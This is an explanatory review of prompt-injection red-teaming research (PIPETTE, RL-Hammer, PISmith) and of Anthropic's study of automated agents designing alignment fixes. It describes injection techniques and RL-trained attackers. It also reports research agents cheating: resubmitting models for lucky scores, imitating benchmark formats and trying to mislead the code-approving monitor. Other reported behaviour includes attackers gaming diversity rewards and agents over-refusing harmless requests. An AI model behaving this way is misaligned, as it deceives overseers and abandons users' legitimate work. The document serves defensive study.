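*PIPETTE*, which four researchers published in November 2026, describes an experiment in which an attacker with more successes seemed to produce a less robust model. This is surprising because adversarial training trains the model on the generation layer's successful attacks. The researchers suspect mode collapse, and they built a system, also called PIPETTE, that rewards an attacker for using new techniques.

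### Two attack tools and 560 tasks

The experiment compares two tools that use reinforcement learning to train a language model to write prompt injections. *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) introduced RL-Hammer, whose attacks succeeded in 98% of tests on GPT-4o and 72% on GPT-5. *PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) describes the other tool, designed for well-defended models, against which nearly all early attacks fail.

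Each tool attacked two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B, on the same 560 tasks. Each task combines something the user wants with something the attacker wants, such as a transfer to the attacker's account. The researchers saved every injection that worked at any point while the tool was learning. They then retrained the model on each tool's collection in two ways:

- *Supervised fine-tuning* records what the model does when its data contains no injection, and trains it to take the same actions when an injection is present.
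- Reinforcement learning lets the model choose its own actions and rewards it for completing the user's task without carrying out the attacker's.

The researchers tested the retrained models on 40 tasks from AgentDojo, a separate benchmark for agents, using three attacks that they had not used in training. ChatInject is a fixed attack that imitates the formatting of a chat. The other two, TAP and a genetic search, are adaptive and revise an injection up to about 250 times per task. The *worst-case* rate is the highest of the three attack success rates.

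On Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the 560 tasks and RL-Hammer on 33.39%. PISmith collected 7,132 successful injections and RL-Hammer 4,282. Yet after reinforcement learning, the worst-case rate was 47.5% for the model trained on PISmith's attacks and 27.5% for the one trained on RL-Hammer's.

### Four comparisons on 40 tasks

The table shows on how many of the 40 tasks the most successful attack hijacked the retrained model.

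| Model and retraining method | Trained on PISmith's attacks | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 19 | 11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised fine-tuning | 8 | 6 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 5 | 6 |

Only the gap between 19 and 11 exceeds two tasks. A standard test for two rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, each measured on *n* tasks, calculates

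*z* = (*p*₁ − *p*₂) / √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

where *p* is the average of the two rates. Here *z* is 0.2/0.108, or about 1.85, which is just below the usual threshold of 1.96. If the two models were equally robust, a gap at least this large would occur about 6% of the time.

This test treats the two sets of tasks as unrelated, but both models faced the same 40. A paired test would be more suitable, since it considers only the tasks on which one model resisted and the other didn't. Its result depends on how many of the 11 tasks were among the 19, which can't be determined from the totals. If all of them were, chance would produce such a gap less than 1% of the time, compared with about 20% if none were.

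The Llama comparisons hardly test the claim, because the two tools did about equally well on that model. PISmith broke 153 of the 560 tasks and RL-Hammer broke 141, and their collections differed in size by only 7%. The other two comparisons, on Qwen3-4B, gave opposite results.

The experiment therefore supports the more cautious conclusion in *PIPETTE* that a high success rate doesn't guarantee a better fix, but it doesn't establish that more successful attacks lead to a weaker one. PISmith broke twice as many tasks on Qwen3-4B, but its attacks brought no clear benefit with either retraining method. In *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, Zorz (2026) gives the counts of 19 and 11 and calls the test small. Zorz still presents the result as a pattern in three out of four setups, although a fair coin would produce at least three heads in four tosses 31% of the time.

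A test on about 90 tasks would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between 47.5% and 27.5%. Repeating the retraining would also help, since reinforcement learning can produce different models from the same data. The researchers used only 40 tasks because the two adaptive attacks could require 209,160 runs per model on the full set of 420.

### Why an attacker repeats itself

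Both tools have the attacker write a group of injections for the same task and score each one against the group. An injection gets a reward *r* of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, and its *advantage* is

*A* = (*r* − *μ*) / *σ*

where *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If one of 16 injections succeeds, its advantage is about 3.9 and that of each failure is −0.26. Training then makes the successful text much more likely and the others slightly less likely. The next groups contain more injections of the same kind, so the attacker has fewer chances to discover another technique that works equally well.

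PISmith has two features meant to help the attacker learn from rare successes. It multiplies their advantage, for example by up to five, and gives the attacker a bonus for *entropy*, the unpredictability of its word choices. The bonus shrinks as the success rate rises. This suits Yin and colleagues' purpose of finding out whether a defence can be broken, but a developer who needs training data wants the attacker to keep exploring after it finds an attack that works.

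With RL-Hammer, the repetition can be extreme. Wen and colleagues report that the attacker often settles on a universal strategy, such as putting the same sentences before and after every goal. They point out that anyone could then reuse those sentences without the attacker model. They also tried four rewards for diversity in the attacks' wording or meaning, but the attacker often earned them by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

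Measures of this kind compare whole texts, and much of a text depends on the attacker's goal. For example, an attacker might claim in one injection that the user's task is finished and request a payment to a certain account. In a second, the attacker might make the same claim in other words but request that a report be forwarded. In a third, the attacker might request the same payment as in the first but present it as an item on the user's to-do list. The first and third share an account number and several words, so these measures may rate them as the most similar pair. But the first two use the same technique, and a model that learns to distrust claims that its task is finished could resist both.

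*Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) makes the same criticism of measures that compare embeddings, which need not produce variety in attack style or risk type. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports separate scores for the diversity of attacks and of their style, but acknowledges that diversity is hard to measure.

### A dictionary of techniques

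PIPETTE's attacker, PIPETTE-Red, gets an additional reward that depends on technique. The method adapts work on jailbreaks by Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2026), who broke attacks down into reusable skills in *Adversarial Déjà Vu*. They found that covering more skills, and not just adding more data, was key to resisting new attacks. PIPETTE-Red works as follows:

1. A language model, the *extractor*, reads each successful injection. For every technique it finds, it writes a name, copies the relevant passage and explains how the passage redirects the agent, without mentioning the particular task.
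2. An embedding model converts each explanation into a list of numbers.
3. An algorithm learns a dictionary of 32 basic techniques from these lists, and a language model writes a description of each one.
4. For a new injection, the software finds the few basic techniques whose combination comes closest to its explanation. Another language model, the *grader*, reads the descriptions of up to five of them and rates from 1 to 5 how completely they explain the injection.
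5. The attacker earns more if the injection succeeds and the dictionary explains it poorly.

The third step looks for the dictionary *D* and weights *G* that minimise

½‖*X* − *DG*‖² + α‖*G*‖₁

where the columns of *X* are the embedded explanations. The first term is small if combinations of basic techniques reproduce the explanations well. The second term penalises large weights, so that each combination uses only a few techniques. Two rewordings of one trick can then share an entry, while an injection that combines two tricks can use both of their entries.

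The rating *g* becomes an *explainability score* between 0 and 1. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the formula in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, which presents RETA, an earlier version of the system by the same four researchers:

*E* = (*g* − 1) / 4

If an injection uses several techniques, PIPETTE averages their scores. The reward for covering a new technique is

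*r* = *s*(1 − *E*)

where *s* is 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails. A successful attack with a rating of 2 has a score of 0.25 and earns 0.75. One with a rating of 5 earns nothing extra, and neither does any failed attack. RETA's diversity reward lacked the factor *s*, so an attacker could earn it with unusual text that didn't work.

Suppose that in a group of six injections, three fail, two succeed with a familiar technique rated 5, and one succeeds with a new technique rated 2. For success alone, the advantage is 1 for each successful attack and −1 for each failure. For coverage, it is 2.24 for the new technique and −0.45 for each of the other five. PIPETTE gives coverage half the weight of success, so the totals are about 2.1 for the new technique, 0.8 for each familiar success and −1.2 for each failure. These totals leave out a small reward for correct formatting and a final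 rescaling. The attacker still learns from familiar successes, but the new technique is reinforced more than twice as strongly.

The software rebuilds the dictionary every 25 training steps. It keeps the earlier records and adds new ones only if they scored below 0.5. A new technique therefore soon becomes familiar, and the attacker can't keep earning the extra reward by repeating it or returning to an older one.

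### Does wider coverage explain the better fix?

To measure coverage, the researchers built dictionaries from each tool's successful attacks and tested how well those dictionaries explained the ChatInject attacks, which were new to all the tools. RL-Hammer's explainability score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama, while PISmith's stayed flat or fell after the first two rebuilds. PIPETTE-Red's score reached about 0.60 on Qwen3-4B and 0.77 on Llama. This fits the idea that the older tools stopped finding new techniques early on.

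The grader's scale is uneven, however, so a score of 0.60 doesn't mean that the dictionary covers 60% of a technique. Suppose a technique has three critical components and the dictionary matches two of them. This 67% coverage gets a rating of 2, but the grader then subtracts a point because a critical component is missing, so the score is 0. During training, this attack would earn the same reward as one that matches nothing in the dictionary.

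A low score may also partly reflect how the dictionary is learned. *PIPETTE* suggests that repeated techniques may dominate the calculation for PISmith. If so, a technique that occurs in only a few of PISmith's 7,132 attacks could be missing from the dictionary. Retraining on the same attacks would have a similar problem, because the model would rarely see that technique.

The models retrained on PIPETTE-Red's attacks were more robust in all four settings:

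| Model and retraining method | RL-Hammer | PISmith | PIPETTE-Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 | 8 | 2 |

These are again worst-case counts out of 40. The gap to the better of the two older tools is three to six tasks, so no single row is conclusive, but the consistency across rows makes this result more convincing than the comparison between PISmith and RL-Hammer.

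It is less clear that coverage is the reason. PIPETTE-Red also collected the most attacks, 8,299 on Qwen3-4B and 2,112 on Llama, so its advantage could come partly from quantity. It worked on 12 tasks per training step and the other tools on four, so each of the 560 tasks came up about five times instead of two. Its attacker was also trained on several simple known attacks before reinforcement learning. A fairer test would train the same attacker with and without the coverage reward, then retrain models on equal numbers of attacks from each.

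He and colleagues came close to this with RETA. They ran RL-Hammer's method with and without a diversity reward, divided each run into five phases and trained a new defender on the attacks from each phase. Without the reward, ChatInject's success rate against these defenders rose from 20% in the first phase to 25% in the last. With the reward, it fell from 50% to 20%. The trends favour the reward, but most of the fall comes from the high starting rate, and the two runs were only five percentage points apart by the last phase.

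Retraining on a narrow collection can still help on average, but the average can hide an attack that has become more successful. In another test, He and colleagues added RL-Hammer's attacks to a set of fixed ones and retrained Qwen3-4B on both. The average success rate of five unfamiliar attacks fell from 33.3% to 19.6%, but the success rate of one of the five rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

### Ignoring the injection and finishing the task

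Refusing is often the right response to a jailbreak but not to an indirect injection, because the agent needs the data that contains the attack. If a user asks an agent to pay an invoice and someone has hidden an instruction in it, the agent has to ignore the instruction but still use the amount and the account number.

Retraining made the models less useful in every combination the researchers tried. The table shows how many of 97 AgentDojo tasks each model completed without any attack.

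| Model and source of attacks | Before | After reinforcement learning | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer | 60 | 53 | 48 |
| Qwen3-4B, PISmith | 60 | 59 | 52 |
| Qwen3-4B, PIPETTE-Red | 60 | 58 | 57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, RL-Hammer | 39 | 29 | 15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, PISmith | 39 | 25 | 16 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, PIPETTE-Red | 39 | 34 | 29 |

Supervised fine-tuning produced the lowest attack success rates, but on Llama with the older tools' attacks it also more than halved the number of completed tasks. An agent that fails at most tasks will often fail at the attacker's too. The main comparison on Qwen3-4B may have the same problem. The model trained on RL-Hammer's attacks followed eight fewer injections than the one trained on PISmith's, but it also completed six fewer ordinary tasks, so it may have been less likely to act at all rather than better at recognising attacks.

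Supervised fine-tuning probably does more damage because the model only copies recorded actions and gets no feedback when it departs from them. Reinforcement learning gives feedback on the model's own actions, but only as a single reward for the whole run. An agent that ignores the hidden instruction but stops before paying the invoice gets 0, the same as an agent that sends money to the attacker. The reward doesn't show that the agent was right to ignore the instruction and wrong to stop.

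A successful run has the opposite problem, since training reinforces everything the agent did in it. Suppose the agent also refused to open a harmless attachment that it didn't need for the task. The reward strengthens this refusal along with the useful steps, and the agent may learn to avoid attachments in general. It then gives up too early on a task that depends on one.

RETA further increased the incentive to stop by rewarding resistance and task completion separately, so an agent that gave up at once still earned the full reward for resistance. He and colleagues found that agents sometimes rejected harmless data, dropped details they needed or stopped before finishing part of the task. Some agents also described an instruction as untrustworthy in their reasoning and then carried it out.

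### Feedback on individual tokens

PIPETTE's defence side, PIPETTE-Blue, first teaches the agent that before it acts, it must identify any attempt in the latest data to redirect it and confirm that each planned tool call serves a goal the user authorised. Data can supply details for such a goal but can't add a new one. In the invoice example, the agent may take the account number from the document but may not follow an instruction there to change a standing payment. These checks wouldn't help if the attacker had replaced the account number instead, because the user did ask the agent to pay the invoice.

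Reinforcement learning then rewards both the outcome and the reasoning, which a judge model checks at each step. PIPETTE-Blue also gives feedback on every token the agent writes. The developer planted the injection, so the training software knows exactly which text the agent should ignore. It takes what the agent wrote and has the same model calculate the probability of each token twice: once after an instruction to ignore the injection, and once after an instruction to obey it. The feedback for a token *y* is

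*r*(*y*) = log(*P*₊(*y*) / *P*₋(*y*))

where *P*₊ is the probability with the safe instruction and *P*₋ the probability with the unsafe one. Suppose a token in the agent's payment of the invoice has a probability of 0.6 with the safe instruction and 0.2 with the unsafe one. Its feedback is log 3, or about 1.1. A token that names the attacker's account might have probabilities of 0.02 and 0.4, which gives −3.0. PIPETTE subtracts the average over the batch, limits the result to between −2 and 2, and adds a tenth of it to the advantage for the whole run. If the average is 0, the payment token gains 0.11 and the attacker's account number loses 0.2.

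The agent can therefore get credit for useful steps in a failed run. The comparison uses two instructions because each changes the prompt's form as well as its meaning. With only the safe instruction, the feedback might reward a change in formatting. Both instructions have the same layout, so this effect should largely cancel out.

The researchers tested the components on Qwen3-4B, all with PIPETTE-Red's attacks. The first two columns of figures cover 420 tasks under ChatInject, and the last covers the 97 ordinary tasks.

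| Training | Hijacked | User's task completed under attack | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 194 | 134 | 60 |
| Reward for the whole run | 15 | 191 | 58 |
| With the two checks | 10 | 239 | 59 |
| With the checks and token feedback | 6 | 244 | 63 |

Most of the protection comes from ordinary reinforcement learning on PIPETTE-Red's attacks. The checks mainly help the agent finish the user's task during an attack. Token feedback accounts for most of the improvement on ordinary tasks, but this is only four tasks out of 97. On Llama, the complete method raised completed ordinary tasks from 39 to 40. So there is good evidence that PIPETTE-Blue avoids the usual loss of usefulness, but only weak evidence that it makes agents more useful.

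### Results on fixed and adaptive attacks

PIPETTE cut the average success rate of five fixed attacks on AgentDojo from 33.3% to 0.48% on Qwen3-4B, from 13.5% to 0.43% on Llama, and from 47.3% to 2.2% on GPT-OSS-20B, Wei and colleagues' main target. Other retrained models also resist such attacks well. Meta-SecAlign, an earlier defence based on Llama, has an average attack success rate of 0.81%, but it completes only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 40 for PIPETTE.

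Filters show the same trade-off. PromptGuard, which discards any data it considers suspicious, reduced ChatInject's success rate on Qwen3-4B to 0.24%, while PIPETTE reduced it to 1.43%. But the agent completed the user's task in only 16% of these tests with PromptGuard, compared with 58% with PIPETTE.

The differences between the defences are clearer under the adaptive attacks. The table shows how many of the 40 selected tasks each attack succeeded on. SecOPD is another earlier defence that retrains the model.

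| Model | Defence | TAP | Genetic search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 3 | 7 |
| | Meta-SecAlign | 1 | 5 |
| | PIPETTE | 0 | 1 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | None | 16 | 28 |
| | SecOPD | 6 | 12 |
| | PIPETTE | 1 | 2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Built-in training only | 20 | 37 |
| | PIPETTE | 2 | 4 |

The reductions on the two larger models are far too big to be due to chance, so the evidence that PIPETTE works as a whole is much stronger than the evidence from the experiment that motivated it. On Llama, the attacks broke few tasks even without a defence, so a defence could make little difference. The protection made the Qwen3.6-27B agent less likely to complete the user's task. It did so in 39 of the 40 cases before retraining, but afterwards in only 35 under TAP and 36 under the genetic search.

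The researchers chose these 40 tasks because fixed attacks had already succeeded on them against an unprotected Qwen3-4B, and favoured those on which the agent had also completed the user's task. The tasks therefore don't represent ordinary use, and the test is demanding for Qwen3-4B but not necessarily for other models. The training tasks come from AgentDyn, an extension of AgentDojo. The two benchmarks have no tasks in common, but they share some tools and have some similar attacker goals.

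Stronger attackers would probably break more tasks. A model with only 4 billion parameters wrote the adaptive attacks. It could see how the agent responded, but its instructions contained nothing specific to PIPETTE. An attacker who knew about the two checks could try to make the injected action look like a necessary part of the user's task. The retrained agents are also small, at 4 to 27 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to larger models.

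The measure of technique also depends on small models, an extractor with 1.7 billion parameters and a grader with 14 billion. Nobody has compared the grader's ratings with human ones. If the extractor describes one trick in two different ways, the grader may count it as two techniques, and the attacker would earn a reward for the extractor's inconsistency. RL-Hammer's attacker exploited the measures of wording in a similar way. A reviewer could check for this by reading a sample of the attacks with high coverage rewards and counting how many contain a new technique.

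PIPETTE also runs only one round of attacks and retraining, whereas GPT-Red's defenders keep changing as it attacks them. PIPETTE's attacker learns against the original model, so it can't discover weaknesses that the retraining creates. The researchers suggest that a second round may be difficult to start, because an attacker that rarely succeeds against the hardened agent has few successes to learn from. PISmith's methods for learning from rare successes address this problem, so a second round could combine them with a reward for new techniques.

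## Anthropic's automated researchers: searching for a fix and testing it

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 design the retraining methods, a task PIPETTE's researchers did themselves. The agents proposed changes to a model's training, carried them out and measured whether a known failure became less common. They therefore recommend a training program that they have already run on the affected model, whereas advice from a catalogue depends only on how someone has labelled the finding.

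*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) described an earlier agent of this kind in March, which retrained models to reduce failures such as political bias. Chen and colleagues published their study in August and later gave it a more cautious title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*.

### One attempt at a fix

The study covers ten failures. For each one, four agents first searched the literature and wrote a survey of published methods. Five research agents then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, making one attempt after another:

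1. The agent reads the survey, the results of earlier attempts and a briefing, which defines the failure, names the benchmarks and gives the model's current scores.
2. It chooses a method and explains it in a short paper. The software locks this paper before training, so the agent can't change its reasoning to fit the result.
3. A monitor, also based on Claude Opus 4.8, checks the code for forbidden shortcuts.
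4. The approved program trains the target for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
5. A separate evaluator scores the trained model and posts the result where all five agents can see it.

The agents could change the training objective, build their own training data or adjust the target model's activations. They could not use benchmark data or text written by Claude or any other larger model. If text from larger models had been allowed, Claude could have written good answers for the target to imitate, and the experiment would have tested Claude's behaviour more than the training method.

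The score for each benchmark is the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method closes,

*c* = (*s* − *s*₀) / (1 − *s*₀)

where *s*₀ is the model's score before training and *s* its score afterwards. A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap. Each failure has three to five benchmarks, and the overall score is the geometric mean of their results. A method that closes 90%, 60% and 30% of the gap on three benchmarks gets (0.9 × 0.6 × 0.3)^(1/3), or about 55%. If it closes 90% on two of them and nothing on the third, it gets 0. The agents therefore gain nothing from a method that leaves one benchmark unimproved.

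### Results for the ten failures

The table shows the best result for each failure that also passed a check on general ability.

| Failure | What the model does | Methods tried | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a measure of success | 44 | 96% |
| Deception | States what it knows to be false, under pressure | 163 | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in data | 151 | 79% |
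| Jailbreaks | Complies with disguised harmful requests | 152 | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's group shape what it writes | 170 | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or misuses personal information | 209 | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 162 | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 200 | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 188 | 39% |
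| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 221 | 26% |

(The paper gives a total of 1,601 methods, but these counts add up to 1,660.)

All ten failures became less common on the benchmarks, but the improvements described as "mitigated" varied widely in size. Closing 26% of the gap would raise a score of 0.6 only to about 0.7. The targets were small open models, with 2 to 7 billion parameters, and Chen and colleagues chose those with the most room for improvement. A model whose developer has already worked on a failure would probably improve less.

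### Teaching a model to correct a false premise

For deception, the target model was Google's Gemma 2 2B. The agent's paper starts by diagnosing the problem. Asked for the capital of Australia, the model correctly answers Canberra, but if a prompt claims that the capital is Sydney and asks the model to continue the text, it repeats the error. The model can already recall the correct fact, so teaching it more facts would not help.

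Training the model to ignore whatever the prompt adds to the question is an obvious fix that might also teach it to ignore users' legitimate instructions, such as a request for a particular format.

The agent's solution uses pairs of prompts that are identical except that one contains a true statement and the other a false one. The model learns to continue from the true statement and to correct the false one. Because nothing else differs, it can't succeed by contradicting every statement. Other examples train the model to give the same answer under pressure as it would without it, and a further group trains it to follow formatting instructions. The training set has about 2,000 to 2,600 examples, and the target answers come from Gemma itself, apart from fixed phrases that introduce a correction.

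This method closed 82% of the gap on the three deception benchmarks. It also improved results on DeceptionBench, which the agents had not optimised for, and worked on a version of Gemma that was 4.5 times as large.

The final test used Petri with new scenarios, and the judge scored the worst deception in each conversation from 1 to 10. Over 100 conversations, the average fell from 7.5 to about 5.7, only about 28% of the way to the best possible score of 1. This figure isn't strictly comparable with the 82%, because a single lie can determine the score of a whole conversation. Still, the 82% doesn't measure the share of deception that the training removed. For prompt injection, the Petri score fell from 8.7 to 2.1, or 86% of the way to 1.

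### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety. The researchers had up to eight hours per idea and followed the same rules as the agents. Their ideas covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours of searching on average. The agents' best method closed 67% of the gap on jailbreaks, compared with 10% for the best human idea, and 26% on sycophancy, compared with 12%.

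Anthropic doesn't treat this as a direct comparison, mainly because the human researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any results and couldn't revise them. On deception, the best human idea used the same core mechanism as the agents' best method, which was to train the model towards its own honest answers. The agents' advantage there may come more from repeated testing than from a better initial idea.

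Choosing the best of about 150 attempts also inflates the agents' score. If 150 methods all closed exactly 50% of the gap, and each measurement varied randomly with a standard deviation of 5 points, the highest measured score would be about 63% on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias and add that researchers at leading AI companies might have produced stronger ideas with more time and better incentives.

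In its summary of the study, Anthropic compares 85% for the agents on deception with 20% for humans. The agents' figure averages the best method from each of several runs, while the human figure averages six individual ideas. Anthropic also reports that the agents' best method outperformed the best human idea by only 20%, so the best human idea did much better than the human average.

At $4 an hour for each agent, five agents working for 48 hours cost $960, excluding the compute for training. A researcher who spent eight hours on one idea at $150 an hour cost $1,200. For about the same price, an owner can get one proposal from an expert or more than a hundred tested proposals from agents, provided that suitable benchmarks already exist.

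Starting from human ideas didn't help either. Chen and colleagues gave the agents a human idea in each of 30 runs, and these runs did about as well as 30 others without one. In a separate experiment on jailbreaks, they gave each of five agents a different idea, but the extra variety disappeared within about 20 methods.

The agents generally tried a narrow range of methods. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. This narrowness resembles mode collapse in an attacker model, but it may do less harm here because an owner needs only one fix that works. When Chen and colleagues forced the agents to propose more unusual methods, the winning method did much better on Petri's power-seeking tests but worse on its sycophancy tests.

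### Which tests the agents could see

The agents knew the names of the benchmarks they were optimising for, but the evaluator kept the test questions private and returned only scores. This protection was incomplete because the benchmarks are public and the agents could search the web, so the monitor had to catch any method that used the benchmarks' contents.

For each failure, the researchers also kept one benchmark hidden in an account that the agents had no permission to read. For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. If scores were equally likely to rise or fall, the chance of all ten rising would be about 1 in 1,000. However, some hidden benchmarks differed more from the visible ones than others did. The hidden test for power seeking used other games from the same collection, while the one for prompt injection used an agent with tools instead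 of text prompts.

The researchers then used the hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods, so it was no longer an independent test of the chosen methods. Petri was an independent test because nobody had used its scores to select anything in these runs. The chosen methods did better than the untrained model for almost every failure and conversation length.

Chen and colleagues repeated the training on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the improvements persisted. In four cases the larger model came from a different developer, which is good evidence that the methods don't depend on one model's peculiarities. But the largest model had only 14 billion parameters.

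A second monitor later read the records of all 1,601 attempts and confirmed cheating in 39. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same model hoping for a luckier score, which one agent called "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten, the agent wrote training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight it tried to mislead the monitor that approved the code. Some attempts fit more than one group. Only one of the 39, a resubmission that got a lucky score, ranked in the top three for the failure it was meant to fix, and the researchers reported none of them as a fix.

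The true number may be higher, though Anthropic expects that most of the cheating was easy to find because the agents often wrote about their intentions in their reasoning. It acknowledges that future models may be less open about their intentions.

### What the fixes cost

Every method had to pass tests of general knowledge, school mathematics and instruction-following. The evaluator rejected a method only if the 95% confidence interval for the trained model's score was entirely below the original model's. This rule is lenient because two intervals can overlap even when a standard test would find a significant difference. With about 200 questions per test, the trained model's score could drop by roughly 11 to 13 points and the method would still pass.

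Instruction-following scores fell with all ten reported fixes, and by 9.5 to 12 points with five of them. None of these drops was large enough to rule out a fix, but a drop in all ten is very unlikely to be due to chance. The reward-hacking fix also lowered the mathematics score by 10 points. Anthropic says in its summary that the agents found fixes "without degrading capabilities". The paper's revised wording, that the methods "largely" preserve capabilities, fits the evidence better.

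The main experiments also didn't check whether a fix for one failure made another worse, but two larger experiments did. Twelve agents worked for a week on a model with 32 billion parameters, and another twelve on one with 72 billion. Petri scored each attempt on ten kinds of harm, including several that the main study doesn't cover, such as encouraging self-harm. The evaluator rejected methods that significantly worsened any of the ten, made the model incoherent, made it more likely to recognise a test or made it refuse more harmless requests.

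The best accepted methods reduced the average harm score from 6.2 to 4.9 on the smaller model and from 6.5 to 4.3 on the larger one. Reducing one kind of harm seldom made another worse, and the main conflict was between reducing harm and preserving helpfulness.

On the 32-billion-parameter model, the method with the highest safety score reached 48, while the best accepted method reached 22. The evaluator rejected the higher-scoring method because it made the model refuse too often. The model's average over-refusal score rose from 1.01 to 1.87, on a scale where 1 means no unjustified refusals and 10 means refusing a plainly harmless request. The average would rise by about as much if one conversation in ten scored 10 and the rest stayed near 1. Of the 73 methods rejected on this model, 69 failed the over-refusal check. Without that check, the search would have selected a fix that makes the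 model safer partly by making it less useful.

### When a fix overfits its test

A search for fixes can overfit its detector, just as a search for attacks can. The search keeps whatever raises the score, and a model can score better by learning the quirks of a test while still failing in other situations.

Chen and colleagues showed this by giving agents only one benchmark. For prompt injection, the best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and −11.9% on the other, where the model became easier to attack. They then repeated the test on jailbreaks, with three teams of eight agents and a different benchmark for each team. Each team's best method improved the score on its own benchmark but made almost no difference, on average, on the benchmarks the team hadn't seen.

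Making the model refuse more requests was again an effective shortcut. With HarmBench as the only benchmark, methods that failed the over-refusal check closed 80.1% of the gap on average, compared with 28.6% for those that passed. In the worst cases across these experiments, the model answered only 6% of harmless requests.

The researchers use several benchmarks at once, take the geometric mean of the scores and confirm the result on tests that the agents can't see. They recommend using as many benchmarks as possible because it is hard to predict which ones will lead to fixes that generalise. The results on the hidden benchmarks and in Petri show that this approach works to a considerable extent.

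For deception and prompt injection, Chen and colleagues also ran Petri on weaker methods. On deception, a method from the middle of the ranking scored 5.4, slightly better than the winner's 5.7, although the difference is within the margin of error. On prompt injection, the middle method achieved 6.2 of the winner's 6.6 points of improvement. For these two failures, the gains between the middle and the top of the ranking therefore brought little or no measurable benefit outside the benchmarks. This may be because of overfitting, or because such small models can't become much safer with half an hour of training. The researchers don't claim to know which explanation is right, and four methods per failure are too few to decide.

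In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet received most of its safety training. In about 60 hours, the agent found a set of roughly 2,400 examples that closed 65% of the gap in Petri's scores, compared with 72% for the released model. But the agent had used Petri's scores to choose among its attempts, and the experiment had no independent test, so the 65% may partly reflect adaptation to Petri. Diario TI's *Un estudio de Anthropic explora cómo la IA puede mejorar la seguridad* notes that the result covers only the dimensions tested and doesn't show that the agent can reproduce the whole safety process behind a commercial model.

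*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) raises the broader objection that automated safety research may contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, and so create false confidence. Chen and colleagues reply that their task is safer to automate because benchmarks chosen in advance decide whether a fix works. This protects against an agent that talks people into accepting a bad fix, but not against faults in the benchmarks. Several of the benchmarks rely on judge models, whose errors the search can exploit.

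The German magazine article *Alignment sofort automatisiert* similarly points out that better results on ten defined tests don't prove robustness outside them. Chen and colleagues have published their code and benchmarks, so other teams can repeat the experiments with their own tests.

### Who can use this method

Testing fixes by experiment can reveal differences between training methods that a general recommendation to retrain would miss. On sycophancy, Chen and colleagues restricted the agents to ordinary supervised fine-tuning on any data they chose to build, and the best method closed only 4.5% of the gap. This rose to 18.7% when the agents could also train the model to stay close to the output probabilities of a frozen copy of itself, and to 26.4% with no restrictions. The training objective seems to matter more than the data for sycophancy, although each figure comes from a single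 run.

The method requires access to the model's weights and the ability to train it, so a company that rents a model usually can't use it. Even with full access, the agents can change only the model, not the application around it.

The search also needs a benchmark, but a red-team test produces individual findings. Before the agents could work on the injected email from the earlier example, someone would have to turn it into varied test cases, with a reliable way to recognise an unauthorised upload and a separate set of cases that the agents never see. Chen and colleagues list automating this step as future work. Until that is done, the method is better suited to failures that researchers already know how to measure than to newly discovered ones.
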